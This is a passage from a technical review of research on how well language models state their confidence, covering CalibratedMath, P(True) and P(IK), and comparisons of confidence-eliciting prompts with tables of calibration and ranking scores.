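| Stated percentage (fine-tuned) | 0.220 | 0.164 | 0.155 | 0.190 |
| Token probability of the answer | 0.374 | 0.337 | 0.104 | 0.094 |
| Probability of "True" (fine-tuned) | 0.337 | 0.384 | 0.117 | 0.071 |
| Constant confidence | 0.341 | 0.311 | 0.153 | 0.085 |

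On Multi-answer, the stated percentages did best by a wide margin. Both measures based on token probabilities were far too low for these easier questions. The stated percentages were also too low, but less so, and only they had a Brier score below 0.25, the score from giving every answer 50%.

On Multiply-divide the order is reversed. The stated percentages did slightly worse than the constant and much worse than the answer's token probability.

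The bottom row can also be used to calculate how hard each group was, which helps in judging the other rows. If GPT-3's accuracy on a group is $a$ and every answer gets the same confidence $c$, then the calibration error is $|a - c|$ and the two parts of the Brier score are $(a-c)^2$ and $a(1-a)$. Solving for $a$ gives an accuracy of about 58% on Multi-answer and 18% on Multiply-divide, with $c$ at about 26% in both cases. Someone who knew those accuracies in advance and gave them as the confidence for every answer would get Brier scores of 0.244 and 0.146. The stated percentages score modestly better than this on Multi-answer and worse on Multiply-divide.

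The fine-tuned model's confidence scores were still informative on Multiply-divide. An average gap of 0.190 between confidence and accuracy contributes at least 0.190² = 0.036 to the Brier score, which leaves roughly 0.119 for the penalty for mixing right and wrong answers. Giving every question the same confidence would make that penalty 0.146, so the model gave lower confidence to the harder questions, though its overall level of confidence was wrong. Lin and colleagues call the model "moderately calibrated" on new kinds of question, which seems a little generous given average gaps of 16 and 19 percentage points.

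A second table in the same paper gives different scores for what appears to be the same model, with Brier scores of 0.290 on Multi-answer and 0.127 on Multiply-divide. These exactly match the appendix's scores for confidence words, so the second table almost certainly reports results for words and the first for percentages. Words scored better than percentages on Multiply-divide, where they beat the constant, but worse on Multi-answer, where a flat 50% would have beaten them. The abstract of the journal version, *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, keeps the claim of moderate calibration but omits the preprint's claim to be the first demonstration of calibrated uncertainty in natural language.

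The range of the training labels seems to matter a great deal. When Lin and colleagues fine-tuned on Multiply-divide instead, where labels above 50% were very rare, the stated percentages scored 0.363 on Multi-answer. Their results also suggest that the fine-tuned model would output a figure such as 96% only if that exact figure had appeared among the labels. The model seems to have treated the percentages more like a fixed set of categories, whereas a person who understood the scale could presumably say 96% without having seen it used.

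### Fifty examples in the prompt

To find out what GPT-3 would do when merely prompted, Lin and colleagues ran a few-shot experiment on the unmodified model.

The prompt for each test question began with a new set of *k* examples, drawn at random from the Add-subtract training set, with *k* ranging from 1 to 50. Each example consisted of a question, GPT-3's answer and the percentage label. The prompt then gave the test question, GPT-3's answer to it and the word "Confidence:", which the model had to follow with a figure.

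With few examples, the confidences were visibly uncalibrated. They began to improve at 25 examples, and with 50 they were close to those of the model fine-tuned on about 2,700. "Close" is a visual judgment here, because Lin and colleagues present this result as a set of calibration curves.

Each confidence label in the prompt summarises how often GPT-3 was right on a batch of marked questions, so a prompt of 50 examples contains the results of a good deal of testing. The result therefore does not show that a user could have simply asked GPT-3 for its confidence and trusted the reply. Branwen's earlier prompt also paired answers with confidences, but a user who makes up such figures by hand has no comparable test results to draw on.

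The researchers also calculated the few-shot model's confidence by averaging the confidences corresponding to its five most probable next tokens, weighted by their probabilities. If the model gave a probability of 0.5 to a label meaning 70% and 0.5 to one meaning 50%, they recorded 60%, although a user would have seen either 70% or 50%. The curve for the fine-tuned model uses only its most probable output. After fine-tuning, averaging changed the Brier score on Multi-answer only from 0.220 to 0.215. Lin and colleagues note that it makes more difference when the model has seen few examples, so it gave the few-shot model some advantage in the comparison.

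New examples were drawn for each question because GPT-3, when given a fixed set, tended to copy the confidence in the last one, much as Zhao and colleagues' model favoured the label nearest the end of the prompt. The model still copies when the examples change, but the copied figure is sometimes too high and sometimes too low, so the errors partly cancel when averaged over many questions. Someone asking one question with one prompt would not get this benefit.

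### How much GPT-3 could already have represented

The Add-subtract examples contain no multiplication or prime numbers, and fifty of them can cover only a small part of the possible questions. Lin and colleagues argue that GPT-3 could hardly have learned from so few examples what makes an answer likely to be wrong. They suggest that it already represented something like this, and that the examples only showed it what to report. They describe the evidence as tentative, but also take it to support the claim that GPT-3 communicates its "actual epistemic state in words".

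Some of the evidence comes from *embeddings*, lists of numbers that a model computes to represent a piece of text. The researchers trained a linear probe, a classifier that takes a weighted sum of these numbers, on embeddings of questions paired with GPT-3's answers to predict whether each answer was right. After training on Add-subtract, the probe had a Brier score of 0.140 on Multiply-divide and 0.312 on Multi-answer. Both scores are better than the constant's, but the first is better by only 0.013, and always predicting 50% would have beaten the second. The embeddings came from a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had fine-tuned to judge similarity of meaning, though Lin and colleagues expect similar results from the original model. Even so, the probe can only show that the information is present, and GPT-3 might have produced its confidences from something else.

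They also tested whether a crude rule would do as well. They fitted a logistic regression, a standard statistical model for predicting probabilities, using the number of digits, the operation and the number format. Its Brier scores were 0.297 on Multi-answer and 0.177 on Multiply-divide, both worse than those of the fine-tuned GPT-3, though on Multi-answer it trailed the version with words by only 0.007. The regression was also at a disadvantage because data about addition and subtraction presumably gave it no way to estimate the difficulty of division. GPT-3 was trained on a great deal of text about arithmetic and could have learned that, in general, long division is hard and naming a number above 100 is easy. GPT-3 would have had that knowledge before the prompt, but it would be knowledge about the questions rather than about its own state.

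Lin and colleagues first used "lowest", "low", "medium", "high" and "highest" as confidence labels, then switched to "john", "sam", "matt", "dan" and "tom" because the names worked very slightly better. If fine-tuning had mainly taught GPT-3 to use ordinary confidence words for an uncertainty it already represented, those words should have worked better than names. GPT-3 seems instead to have learned the labels as an arbitrary code. This counts against the idea that it was imitating how people use words like "high", but it also makes the result look less like natural language and more like a five-way classifier with text outputs.

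The best hint that GPT-3 had information about individual answers may be in a detail of the training. Lin and colleagues stopped after about 2,700 examples because further training matched the labels more closely without improving the Brier score, and sometimes made it worse. Within one sub-task, let $p$ be the stated confidence in an answer, $y$ the outcome (1 or 0) and $\hat{p}_T$ the label. Then the average Brier score is

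$$\mathbb{E}\big[(p-y)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(p-\hat{p}_T)^2\big] + \hat{p}_T(1-\hat{p}_T) - 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[(p-\hat{p}_T)(y-\hat{p}_T)\big]$$

The first term on the right is the distance from the label, and the second is fixed. The last is a bonus for giving right answers more confidence than wrong ones in the same sub-task. If the first term shrinks and the total doesn't, the bonus must have shrunk too. This suggests that the partly trained model could distinguish right from wrong answers to some extent, and that further training on the shared labels was removing that ability. The inference isn't certain, because the training didn't minimise the first term directly. Comparing confidence in right and wrong answers within a single sub-task would be a more direct test.

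### P(True): asking whether a proposed answer is right

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied the problem using token probabilities in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). They worked mainly with four base models of between 800 million and 52 billion parameters, and began with multiple-choice questions. When the prompt labelled the options with letters and the model only had to produce a letter, the largest models' probabilities for the letters were well calibrated on a wide range of tests. This format avoids the problem that Holtzman and colleagues described, because the probability of an answer isn't split among different ways of wording it.

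But choosing among listed options requires only a relative judgment. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration dropped sharply. Even the largest model chose that option too rarely, and giving it 20 examples did not help. Testing whether models could judge a single answer on its own merits required a different question.

They settled on P(True). To measure it, they sampled an answer from the model, then showed the model a new prompt with the question, that answer and two options, "(A) True" and "(B) False". P(True) is the probability the model gives to (A). Unlike the version in CalibratedMath, this one requires no fine-tuning.

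Kadavath and colleagues tested P(True), the probability a model gives that its own answer is correct, on trivia, filling in the last word of a passage, arithmetic, school mathematics problems and short programming tasks. When the 52-billion-parameter model gave an answer a P(True) above 50%, that answer was far more likely to be right than its answers in general. This advantage grew with model size, so the ability to check answers improved faster than the ability to produce them. Part of the trend in calibration is trivial, though, because the small models got nearly every arithmetic and programming question wrong, and a model that is almost always wrong can get an excellent Brier score by giving every answer a probability near zero.

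Models had more difficulty evaluating their own answers than answers from other sources. The largest model was well calibrated on answers taken from multiple-choice tests, though overconfident at the extremes. On its own answers, without examples from the same test, its P(True) still separated right answers from wrong ones but was badly calibrated. In arithmetic, nearly all of its answers had a P(True) above 50%. One likely reason is that a model's own mistakes are, by construction, plausible under that model. Consistent with this, models of every size were better at evaluating answers from smaller models.

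Performance improved when the prompt also included other answers that the model had given. Kadavath and colleagues sampled five answers to a question and listed them all as "brainstormed ideas" before asking about one. If the question is who the third president of the United States was, the list might contain Thomas Jefferson twice and James Monroe, John Adams and George Washington once each, and the model then has to judge Monroe. The list shows the model how much its answers vary. The gain was significant for short answers but smaller for programs and worked solutions, where two correct answers may look different. Researchers can also use the agreement between samples directly as the confidence, without asking the model to judge anything. *Calibrating Large Language Models with Sample Consistency* found that this works significantly better on average than either P(True)-style or stated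 confidence on nine reasoning datasets.

### What examples improve

Kadavath and colleagues compared a fixed prompt with a few-shot prompt containing 20 examples, each with a question, a proposed answer and the correct verdict. The few-shot prompt gave the best Brier scores, and it mostly improved calibration rather than AUROC.

The examples themselves may explain this. Kadavath and colleagues call the fixed prompt "zero-shot", but it contains six worked examples on mixed subjects, three true and three false. The 20 examples, by contrast, came from the same test as the question, so they showed the model roughly how often answers on that test are right. That helps it set its average confidence but does little to improve the ranking. The same reasoning applies to Lin and colleagues' fifty labels, except that those came from a harder group of questions than Multi-answer, so the model couldn't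 just adopt their average.

Si, Gan and colleagues (2022), in *Prompting GPT-3 to Be Reliable*, appear at first to contradict this. They used code-davinci-002, a later GPT-3 model also known as Codex, and measured its confidence by the length-adjusted token probability of its answer. Here are their results on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions also used in the original GPT-3 paper.

| Examples in the prompt | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
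|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 0.117 | 0.208 |
| 4 | 38.3% | 0.134 | 0.210 |
| 8 | 38.8% | 0.244 | 0.255 |
| 16 | 40.5% | 0.189 | 0.233 |
| 64 | 42.8% | 0.134 | 0.221 |

Accuracy rises with each increase in the number of examples, but calibration gets worse up to eight examples and then partly recovers. The model is better calibrated with two examples than with any larger number. The number of examples alone doesn't easily explain the jump in calibration error at eight, which may come from the particular examples in that prompt.

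The two findings concern different examples and different measures of confidence. Kadavath and colleagues' 20 examples included wrong answers marked as wrong. Si and colleagues used the usual format for factual questions, which pairs each question with its correct answer. Sixty-four such pairs show the model what an answer should look like, but don't indicate that it will get most of the questions wrong. They may even make it more confident, since every answer in the prompt is right. So examples can be expected to help calibration when they contain evidence of the model's failures, and there is much less reason to expect this when they don't.

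One result from Kadavath and colleagues fits this explanation less neatly. On multiple-choice questions, they also found better calibration with five examples than with none, though those examples presumably showed only correct answers. But a model given no examples may not reliably answer with a letter, and the first few examples can fix that. Si and colleagues started from two examples, which may already have provided much of the benefit of clarifying the format.

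The choice of questions made a bigger difference than the number of examples. With the same kind of confidence, Si and colleagues obtained an ECE of 0.038 on TriviaQA and 0.250 on HotpotQA, whose questions take at least two steps of reasoning. Most of the error was overconfidence. The ECE on TriviaQA was even lower, at 0.016, when the examples came from Natural Questions. Confidence was more reliable for ranking answers than for estimating the chance that each was right. On Natural Questions with 16 examples, the ECE was a mediocre 0.189, but the model was right 83.1% of the time on the tenth of answers with the highest confidence, compared with 40.5% overall.

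### P(IK): predicting success before answering

A model estimates P(True) after seeing a proposed answer. Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to estimate the probability that they would answer a question correctly, given only the question. They call this probability P(IK), for "I know".

They considered two ways of getting the estimate. The first was to ask the model how confident it was that it could answer, with replies from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%. They had hoped that few-shot prompts would make this work well on unfamiliar kinds of question, but early experiments showed no major gains, so they set it aside and recommended that someone return to it. The second was to add an output to the network that produces a single probability instead of text. All their results for P(IK) come from this second method and therefore don't measure the model's stated confidence.

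For the training data, the researchers sampled 30 answers to each question. If 20 were right and 10 were wrong, the question went into the training set 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know". The training minimised the cross-entropy, which for this question is

$$-20 \log p - 10 \log (1-p)$$

where $p$ is the model's estimate. The minimum is at $p = 2/3$, the share of right answers. Each question therefore has its own target, whereas every question in a CalibratedMath sub-task has the same one. A high share of right answers needn't imply knowledge in the usual sense. Kadavath and colleagues credit Owain Evans with the example of naming a composite number between 1 and 100, where random guessing succeeds about three-quarters of the time.

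They trained the 52-billion-parameter model first on TriviaQA alone and then on four tasks together. The table gives the AUROC and Brier score on each test. A question counts as known if more than half of the sampled answers were right. Neither training set included the school mathematics problems.

| Test | Trained on TriviaQA only: AUROC | Brier score | Trained on four tasks: AUROC | Brier score |
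|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| School mathematics problems | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |

P(IK) was very well calibrated on new trivia questions, but transferred unevenly to other subjects. On arithmetic, the model trained only on trivia ranked the questions extremely well, but its estimates were at the wrong level, as the large drop in its Brier score after broader training shows. On LAMBADA, it gave low estimates to nearly every item, and its Brier score of 0.431 was far worse than the score from estimating 50% every time. Broader training also helped on the school mathematics problems, but it changed the model from mostly underconfident to overconfident.

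P(IK) responded sensibly to material in the prompt, although the training questions had come without any. The estimate was 18% for an obscure question about which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013. It rose to 78% when the researchers put a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question. Hints towards the solution of a mathematics problem also raised the estimate, even when they were faulty, but correct hints raised it more.

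CalibratedMath leaves open whether such a model is estimating its own chance of success or only the general difficulty of the question. Kadavath and colleagues also tested this, using two 12-billion-parameter models with the same design but different training text. They trained each model to predict its own successes on TriviaQA, then looked at questions that only one model got right.

| Average P(IK) | Questions only model A got right | Questions only model B got right |
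|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.463 | 0.408 |
| Model B | 0.409 | 0.477 |

Each model gave higher estimates for questions it could answer itself, but only by about six percentage points. The questions were chosen because the two models differed on them, so a model with precise self-knowledge would show a much larger gap.

Each model had trained on its own record of successes, so even this small gap might come from the record rather than from anything inside the model. To check, the researchers also trained each model on the other's record. When trained to predict model B's successes, B reached an AUROC of 0.872 and A reached 0.846. When trained to predict model A's successes, both reached 0.863. P(IK) therefore seems to reflect mostly how hard a question is for both models, with only a small part specific to the model making the estimate.

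## Prompt comparisons on instruction-tuned models

Instruction tuning made it practical to ask a model for its confidence without giving it any examples. By 2023, many of the companies selling access to instruction-tuned models did not reveal token probabilities, so researchers using those models could only read what the model wrote, or ask the same question many times and count the answers. They therefore began to compare ways of asking. These are the main designs, with the wordings condensed.

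| Design | Sample wording |
|---|---|
| Answer and number together | "Give your best guess and the probability that it is correct." |
| Number in a second turn | "Give your best guess", followed in a new message by "Give the probability that your guess is correct" |
| Several guesses | "Give your four best guesses and the probability that each is correct." |
| Reasoning first | "Explain your thinking step by step, then give your answer and your confidence in it." |
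| Scale of words | "Say how likely your guess is to be correct: almost certain, likely, ..., almost no chance." |
| Repeated sampling with numbers | Any of the prompts above, sent several times. A formula combines the stated numbers with the agreement between the answers. |

Repeated sampling takes several times as much computation as the other methods. It also gives the researcher extra information about how much the model's answers vary, so a better score doesn't show that the model has become better at stating its confidence.

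### Listing several guesses

The founding comparison, *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023), tested five instruction-tuned models: gpt-3.5-turbo (then the model behind ChatGPT), GPT-4, Claude 1, Claude 2 and Llama-2-70B-Chat. The questions came from TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and SciQ, a set of science exam questions. Either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 checked whether each answer meant the same as the reference answer, since a plain string comparison would have rejected many correct answers.

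For their baseline, they sampled ten answers to each question, took the most common one, and used its share of the ten as the confidence, instead of asking the model to state its confidence. They also estimated P(True) by sampling. Here are the calibration errors for gpt-3.5-turbo.

| ECE of gpt-3.5-turbo | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer frequency over ten samples | 0.140 | 0.256 | 0.451 |
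| P(True), estimated by sampling | 0.164 | 0.312 | 0.470 |
| One guess with a probability | 0.068 | 0.234 | 0.389 |
| Two guesses with probabilities | 0.050 | 0.132 | 0.361 |
| Four guesses with probabilities | 0.054 | 0.065 | 0.203 |
| One guess, probability in a second turn | 0.131 | 0.340 | 0.431 |
| Reasoning and guess, probability in a second turn | 0.110 | 0.323 | 0.419 |
| Scale of words, values from a survey of people | 0.062 | 0.166 | 0.306 |

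Asking for four guesses cut the error by more than half on all three tests. It took one reply where the baseline took ten, so extra samples don't explain the gain. The average gap on TruthfulQA was still large, at 20 percentage points. But the result was surprising at the time, because nobody had trained these models specifically to state calibrated confidences, whereas Lin and colleagues had trained GPT-3 to do so.

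Tian and colleagues took the idea of listing alternatives from psychology, where experiments had found that people become less overconfident when they consider how they might be wrong. Listing alternatives might also help for a simpler, arithmetical reason. Usually only one of several competing answers can be right, so their probabilities should add up to no more than 1. A model that gives 20% to its second guess and 10% to its third has at most 70% left for its first. The prompt doesn't require this, but text that lists rival possibilities with probabilities usually follows the rule.

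If listing alternatives mainly lowers the confidence in the top answer, it should help when a model is overconfident and do little good when it isn't. The results for the other models roughly fit this. On TriviaQA, GPT-4 was already well calibrated with a single guess, with an ECE of 0.024, and asking for four guesses raised it to 0.041. On SciQ, four guesses lowered its ECE from 0.201 to 0.056. Claude 1's ECE also rose on TriviaQA, from 0.049 to 0.075, and fell on SciQ, from 0.265 to 0.151.

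Asking for the probability in a second turn made gpt-3.5-turbo's single guesses worse on every test, although the question was nearly the same. Tian and colleagues had no explanation for this, and listed sensitivity to the prompt as a problem for future work.

### What the lower calibration error hides

Tian and colleagues also measured how well confidence ranks answers, with a score they call AUC. It isn't the AUROC. They sort the answers from most to least confident, compute the accuracy of the top fraction $c$, and average over all fractions:

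$$\mathrm{AUC} = \int_0^1 \mathrm{acc}(c)\, dc$$

This *selective AUC* rises when confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, but it also rises when more of the answers are right. If a model gets a fraction $a$ of a large set of questions right, random ordering gives a selective AUC of $a$ and perfect ordering gives $a(1 - \ln a)$. For a model that is right 60% of the time, those values are 0.60 and 0.91.

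The next table compares answer frequency over ten samples with a single guess and its stated probability, on TriviaQA.

| TriviaQA | ECE: frequency | ECE: stated | Selective AUC: frequency | Selective AUC: stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 0.140 | 0.068 | 0.869 | 0.879 |
| GPT-4 | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.950 | 0.937 |
| Claude 1 | 0.074 | 0.049 | 0.915 | 0.839 |
| Claude 2 | 0.089 | 0.072 | 0.882 | 0.903 |
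| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 0.151 | 0.071 | 0.865 | 0.793 |

Stated confidence has the lower calibration error for every model, but a clearly lower selective AUC for Claude 1 and Llama-2-70B-Chat. A user deciding which of Claude 1's answers to check would probably have done better to sample ten answers than to rely on its stated confidence. Some of the gap could be because the most common of ten answers may be right more often than a single guess, but the tables don't give accuracy.

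The four-guess prompt also improved calibration more than ranking. It brought the average confidence closer to the accuracy, but did not make it much easier to tell right answers from wrong ones. On SciQ, going from one guess to four cut gpt-3.5-turbo's ECE from 0.234 to 0.065, while its selective AUC rose only slightly, from 0.744 to 0.763. On TruthfulQA, the ECE fell by almost half, but the selective AUC dropped from 0.545 to 0.455.

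A user who has some marked questions can correct the average level without changing the prompt. Tian and colleagues did this with *temperature scaling*, which fits a single number $\beta$ to the data. (It is unrelated to the temperature setting that controls random sampling.) With two outcomes, right and wrong, a confidence $p$ becomes

$$\tilde{p} = \frac{p^{\beta}}{p^{\beta} + (1-p)^{\beta}}$$

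If $\beta$ is 0.5, a confidence of 90% becomes 75%. The method can't improve how the answers are ranked by confidence, because it leaves their order unchanged. When Tian and colleagues fitted $\beta$ on a fifth of the questions and tested on the rest, the error of gpt-3.5-turbo's single guesses on SciQ fell from 0.234 to 0.084. The four-guess prompt had reached 0.065 without any marked questions. That is its main advantage, but it matters much less to someone who already has 200 of them.

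### Words and round numbers

To score confidence expressed in words, a researcher has to assign each phrase a number. Tian and colleagues used a social-media survey in which 123 people had given numbers for phrases such as "likely". With these values, gpt-3.5-turbo's words were about as well calibrated as its single-guess numbers on TriviaQA, and better calibrated on SciQ and TruthfulQA. In a second version, they replaced the survey values with the model's measured accuracy for each phrase on other questions from the same test. The ECE on TruthfulQA then fell from 0.306 to 0.125, but most of this improvement came from the graded questions used to set the new values, since the model was still choosing from the same phrases.

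Applying the survey values assumes that a model uses the words as people do. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) found that models put probability words in much the same order as people but rate both positive and negative expressions too high. If a model uses "likely" for 80% and people take it to mean 70%, translating its words with the survey values lowers its confidence by ten points, which would improve calibration if the model was overconfident. This could partly explain why words beat numbers on SciQ and TruthfulQA, though the 2026 study didn't test that.

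According to *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026), verbal uncertainty also gives a coarser signal than probability-based methods, and the meaning of a phrase varies between subjects and cultures, so no single conversion table will work everywhere. Stated numbers can be less precise than they look, because people often round them, as *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) points out. In some cases, models use very little of the scale.

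*SteerConf* (Zhou, Jin and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, and reports an extreme case on a task that involved counting the objects in a list. Llama 3, reasoning step by step, got 91.3% of these questions right, with an ECE of 0.087 and an AUROC of 0.50. A model that stated 100% every time would get exactly those scores. GPT-3.5 had an accuracy of 58.1%, an ECE of 0.418 and an AUROC of 0.501, so it too must have stated something very close to 100% for nearly every answer, leaving most of the hundred-step scale unused.

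### Reasoning before the number

In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) ran a comparison at about the same time as Tian and colleagues and reached a more pessimistic conclusion. The first version, from June 2023, covers GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the open model Vicuna on five kinds of task: common sense, arithmetic, symbolic puzzles, ethics and professional knowledge. When asked directly for a confidence from 0% to 100%, the models were highly overconfident.

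Several prompts helped, including one that asked the model to reason first. Tian and colleagues had found no noticeable improvement from reasoning in any variant they tried. In the table for gpt-3.5-turbo, two prompts ask for one guess and then for its probability in a second turn. The one with reasoning does slightly better than the other, but both do worse than asking for one guess and its probability in the same reply.

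The difference between the tasks probably explains much of the disagreement. Tian and colleagues asked for facts, which step-by-step reasoning does little to supply. Reasoning helps more with arithmetic and puzzles, and if a model always states nearly 100% confidence, getting more answers right brings its accuracy closer to its confidence. Zhou and colleagues found this on school mathematics problems, where reasoning reduced GPT-4's ECE from 0.535 to 0.065. Its AUROC only went from 0.520 to 0.521, so its stated confidence still barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

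Xiong and colleagues tried a more elaborate version, in which the model states a confidence $C_i$ for each step of its reasoning and the researchers multiply them:

$$C = \prod_{i=0}^{n-1} C_i$$

Multiplying the confidence in each step gives 73% for three steps at 90% each, and 53% for six. This makes sense if every step has to be right and each figure takes the earlier steps into account. But it also lowers the confidence of any answer the model happens to explain in more steps, so it may reduce an overconfident model's calibration error even if the individual figures carry little information.

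### The best wording depends on the model

Xiong and colleagues asked for a "confidence level", defined as a degree of certainty, while Tian and colleagues asked for the probability that the guess was correct. Yang, Tsai and Yamada (2024), in *On Verbalized Confidence Scores for LLMs*, suspected that the conflicting conclusions came from the prompts. They tested 17 prompts, seven of them from the two earlier papers, on 11 instruction-tuned models and 10 sets of questions. On the same models and questions, the plain prompt based on Tian's gave better-calibrated confidences than the one based on Xiong's, especially on the larger models. A good part of the disagreement therefore came from the wording.

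No single prompt was best for all the models. For those with seven or eight billion parameters, asking for "the probability that your answer is correct" instead of a confidence score was both the smallest change and the most effective. Adding worked examples, asking for four guesses or combining several techniques made these models' confidences much less reliable. The order was reversed for the larger models, which included GPT-4o and an open model with 110 billion parameters. Their best prompt asked for a "best guess" and the probability that it was correct, told the model to consider the difficulty of the task and the limits of its knowledge, and gave five worked examples. With this prompt, the ECE averaged about 0.07.

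Lin and colleagues used measured success rates as the confidences in their examples, but Yang and colleagues chose theirs by hand to cover the range (8%, 24%, 47%, 77% and 89%). In one of their five examples, the question is which country is Europe's largest silk producer, and the answer is "Environment of Italy", with a confidence of 89%. These examples can't have taught a model how often it is right, and may only have shown it that figures well below 90% are allowed. Yang and colleagues also discarded every reply that repeated a confidence from the examples, because the smallest model copied them heavily, so the reported scores leave out some of the harm that examples can do.

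Accuracy varied from about 50% to 90% across the ten sets of questions, but the models' confidence stayed high. Larger models were better calibrated mainly because they got more answers right, and to a lesser extent because they stated lower confidences. On average, even the best prompt only marginally improved how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, though GPT-4o did noticeably better with it.

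Elaborate prompts perform unevenly, so some researchers have gone back to the plain one. *Factual Confidence of LLMs* (2024) used a prompt that asks for a single guess without reasoning, because it was competitive with more complex prompts for many combinations of model, test and measure. Others instead write prompts that tell a model to hedge in proportion to its internal uncertainty, whether or not its answers are right.

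### Caution and repeated sampling

Zhou and colleagues tried telling the model how confident to be. Their plain prompt asks for an answer and a confidence level. A "cautious" version adds that the model is making important decisions and should avoid giving wrong answers with high confidence, and a "very cautious" version adds that it should give low confidence to almost all its answers. Two more versions encourage higher confidence.

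The stronger cautious instruction lowered GPT-3.5's average confidence by 15 to 26 percentage points, depending on the test, while the milder one lowered it by about one point. The "confident" instruction, which was meant to raise confidence, lowered it slightly on every test, and the "very confident" one raised it by five points at most. Confidence was already so high that it had little room to rise.

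On the object-counting questions, the very cautious prompt also improved the ranking. With the plain prompt, GPT-3.5 stated 100% for every answer, but only half were right. With the very cautious prompt, answers at 100% were right about 90% of the time, and those at 10% about 10% of the time. Changing the wording therefore revealed information about correctness that the plain prompt had hidden. This is only one model on one task, which Zhou and colleagues chose as an illustration.

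Their full method, SteerConf, sends all five prompts and combines the replies. If $\mu$ is the average of the five stated confidences, $\sigma$ their standard deviation and $\kappa_{\mathrm{ans}}$ the share of replies that give the most common answer, the final confidence is

$$c = \mu \cdot \kappa_{\mathrm{ans}} \cdot \frac{1}{1 + \sigma/\mu}$$

If the five confidences are 60%, 80%, 90%, 90% and 100%, and four of the five answers agree, the average is 84%, the agreement is 0.8 and the last factor is 0.86. Multiplying these gives a final confidence of 58%. Neither factor can exceed 1, so the formula can lower the average but never raise it, and some improvement in an overconfident model's calibration follows from the formula itself.

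Since SteerConf needs five replies, the right comparison is with other ways of using five replies. Xiong and colleagues had proposed two of these. One sends the same prompt repeatedly with some randomness and counts how often the original answer $\hat{Y}_0$ comes back:

$$C = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{i=1}^{K} \mathbb{1}\{\hat{Y}_i = \hat{Y}_0\}$$

The other method adds a different misleading hint to each prompt and counts how often the answer stays the same. Neither method uses a confidence number stated by the model. Zhou and colleagues ran both, along with a prompt that asks for five guesses in one reply, and averaged the results over five tests. In every case, the model reasoned before answering.

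| Method | Replies | GPT-3.5: ECE | GPT-3.5: AUROC | Llama 3: ECE | Llama 3: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One stated number | 1 | 0.250 | 0.564 | 0.122 | 0.565 |
| Five guesses with probabilities | 1 | 0.178 | 0.652 | 0.186 | 0.541 |
| Agreement between repeated answers | 5 | 0.187 | 0.730 | 0.139 | 0.652 |
| Agreement despite misleading hints | 5 | 0.173 | 0.696 | 0.135 | 0.703 |
| SteerConf | 5 | 0.117 | 0.754 | 0.075 | 0.745 |

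For GPT-3.5, counting repeated answers raised AUROC from 0.564 to 0.730, and SteerConf added only another 0.024. On the school mathematics problems, counting repeated answers beat SteerConf, at 0.927 against 0.856. SteerConf helped Llama 3 more, and it gave the lowest average calibration error for both models.

It isn't clear how much of SteerConf's remaining advantage comes from the cautious and confident wordings, because the method also uses the stated numbers, which the two agreement methods ignore. Isolating the effect of the wordings would require applying the same formula to five repeats of the plain prompt, and no row in the table does that. Small differences also deserve little weight because the paper's tables are inconsistent. For GPT-3.5 on the mathematics problems, with one stated number and reasoning, two tables give an ECE of 0.203 and a third gives 0.101.

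SteerConf can also change which answer the user gets, because it picks one of the five replies according to the final confidence. This reduced GPT-3.5's accuracy from 64.9% to 61.4%. Taking the most common answer instead raised it to 66.8% and left the ECE almost the same (0.129 against 0.126), so this seems the better choice for most purposes.

Stated confidence probably adds information to agreement between repeated answers. A model may give the same wrong answer every time, so that agreement alone yields a confidence of 100%, but its stated confidence may drop in some of the replies. Xiong and colleagues therefore built hybrid methods, which average the stated confidences when the answers agree and lower the result when they don't. Agreement alone beat stated confidence in most of their comparisons, particularly on arithmetic, and a hybrid came first in 13 out of 20. Every method still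 did poorly on questions that needed professional knowledge.

### A probability for every possible answer

Wang, Ma and Liu (2025), in *Don't Miss the Forest for the Trees*, extended the idea of listing alternatives. They prompted the model to reason about all possible answers and give each a probability, so that the probabilities formed a complete distribution. When the question had no fixed list of options, the model added "None of the above" to cover any answers it had left out. They compared this method with asking for one number and with asking for two guesses, and let the model reason first each time.

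These are the results for GPT-4.1. MedQA and the much harder MedXpertQA are multiple-choice medical tests, and MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. HotpotQA and MedCaseReasoning have open questions, and those in MedCaseReasoning are about diagnosing patients.

| GPT-4.1 | Accuracy | ECE: one number | ECE: two guesses | ECE: all answers | AUROC: one number | AUROC: all answers |
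|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 93.6% | 0.053 | 0.041 | 0.073 | 0.679 | 0.812 |
| MMLU-Pro | 80.8% | 0.172 | 0.092 | 0.045 | 0.715 | 0.812 |
| HotpotQA | 68.6% | 0.290 | 0.206 | 0.170 | 0.728 | 0.772 |
| MedCaseReasoning | 64.4% | 0.263 | 0.165 | 0.030 | 0.629 | 0.663 |
| MedXpertQA | 39.7% | 0.564 | 0.402 | 0.290 | 0.551 | 0.656 |

The accuracy column is for answers given without a stated confidence, and asking for confidence changed accuracy only slightly. The full distribution gives the best calibration on every test except MedQA, where GPT-4.1 is right so often that high confidence is nearly always justified. It also improves the ranking on all five tests, which the four-guess prompt of 2023 did not reliably do.

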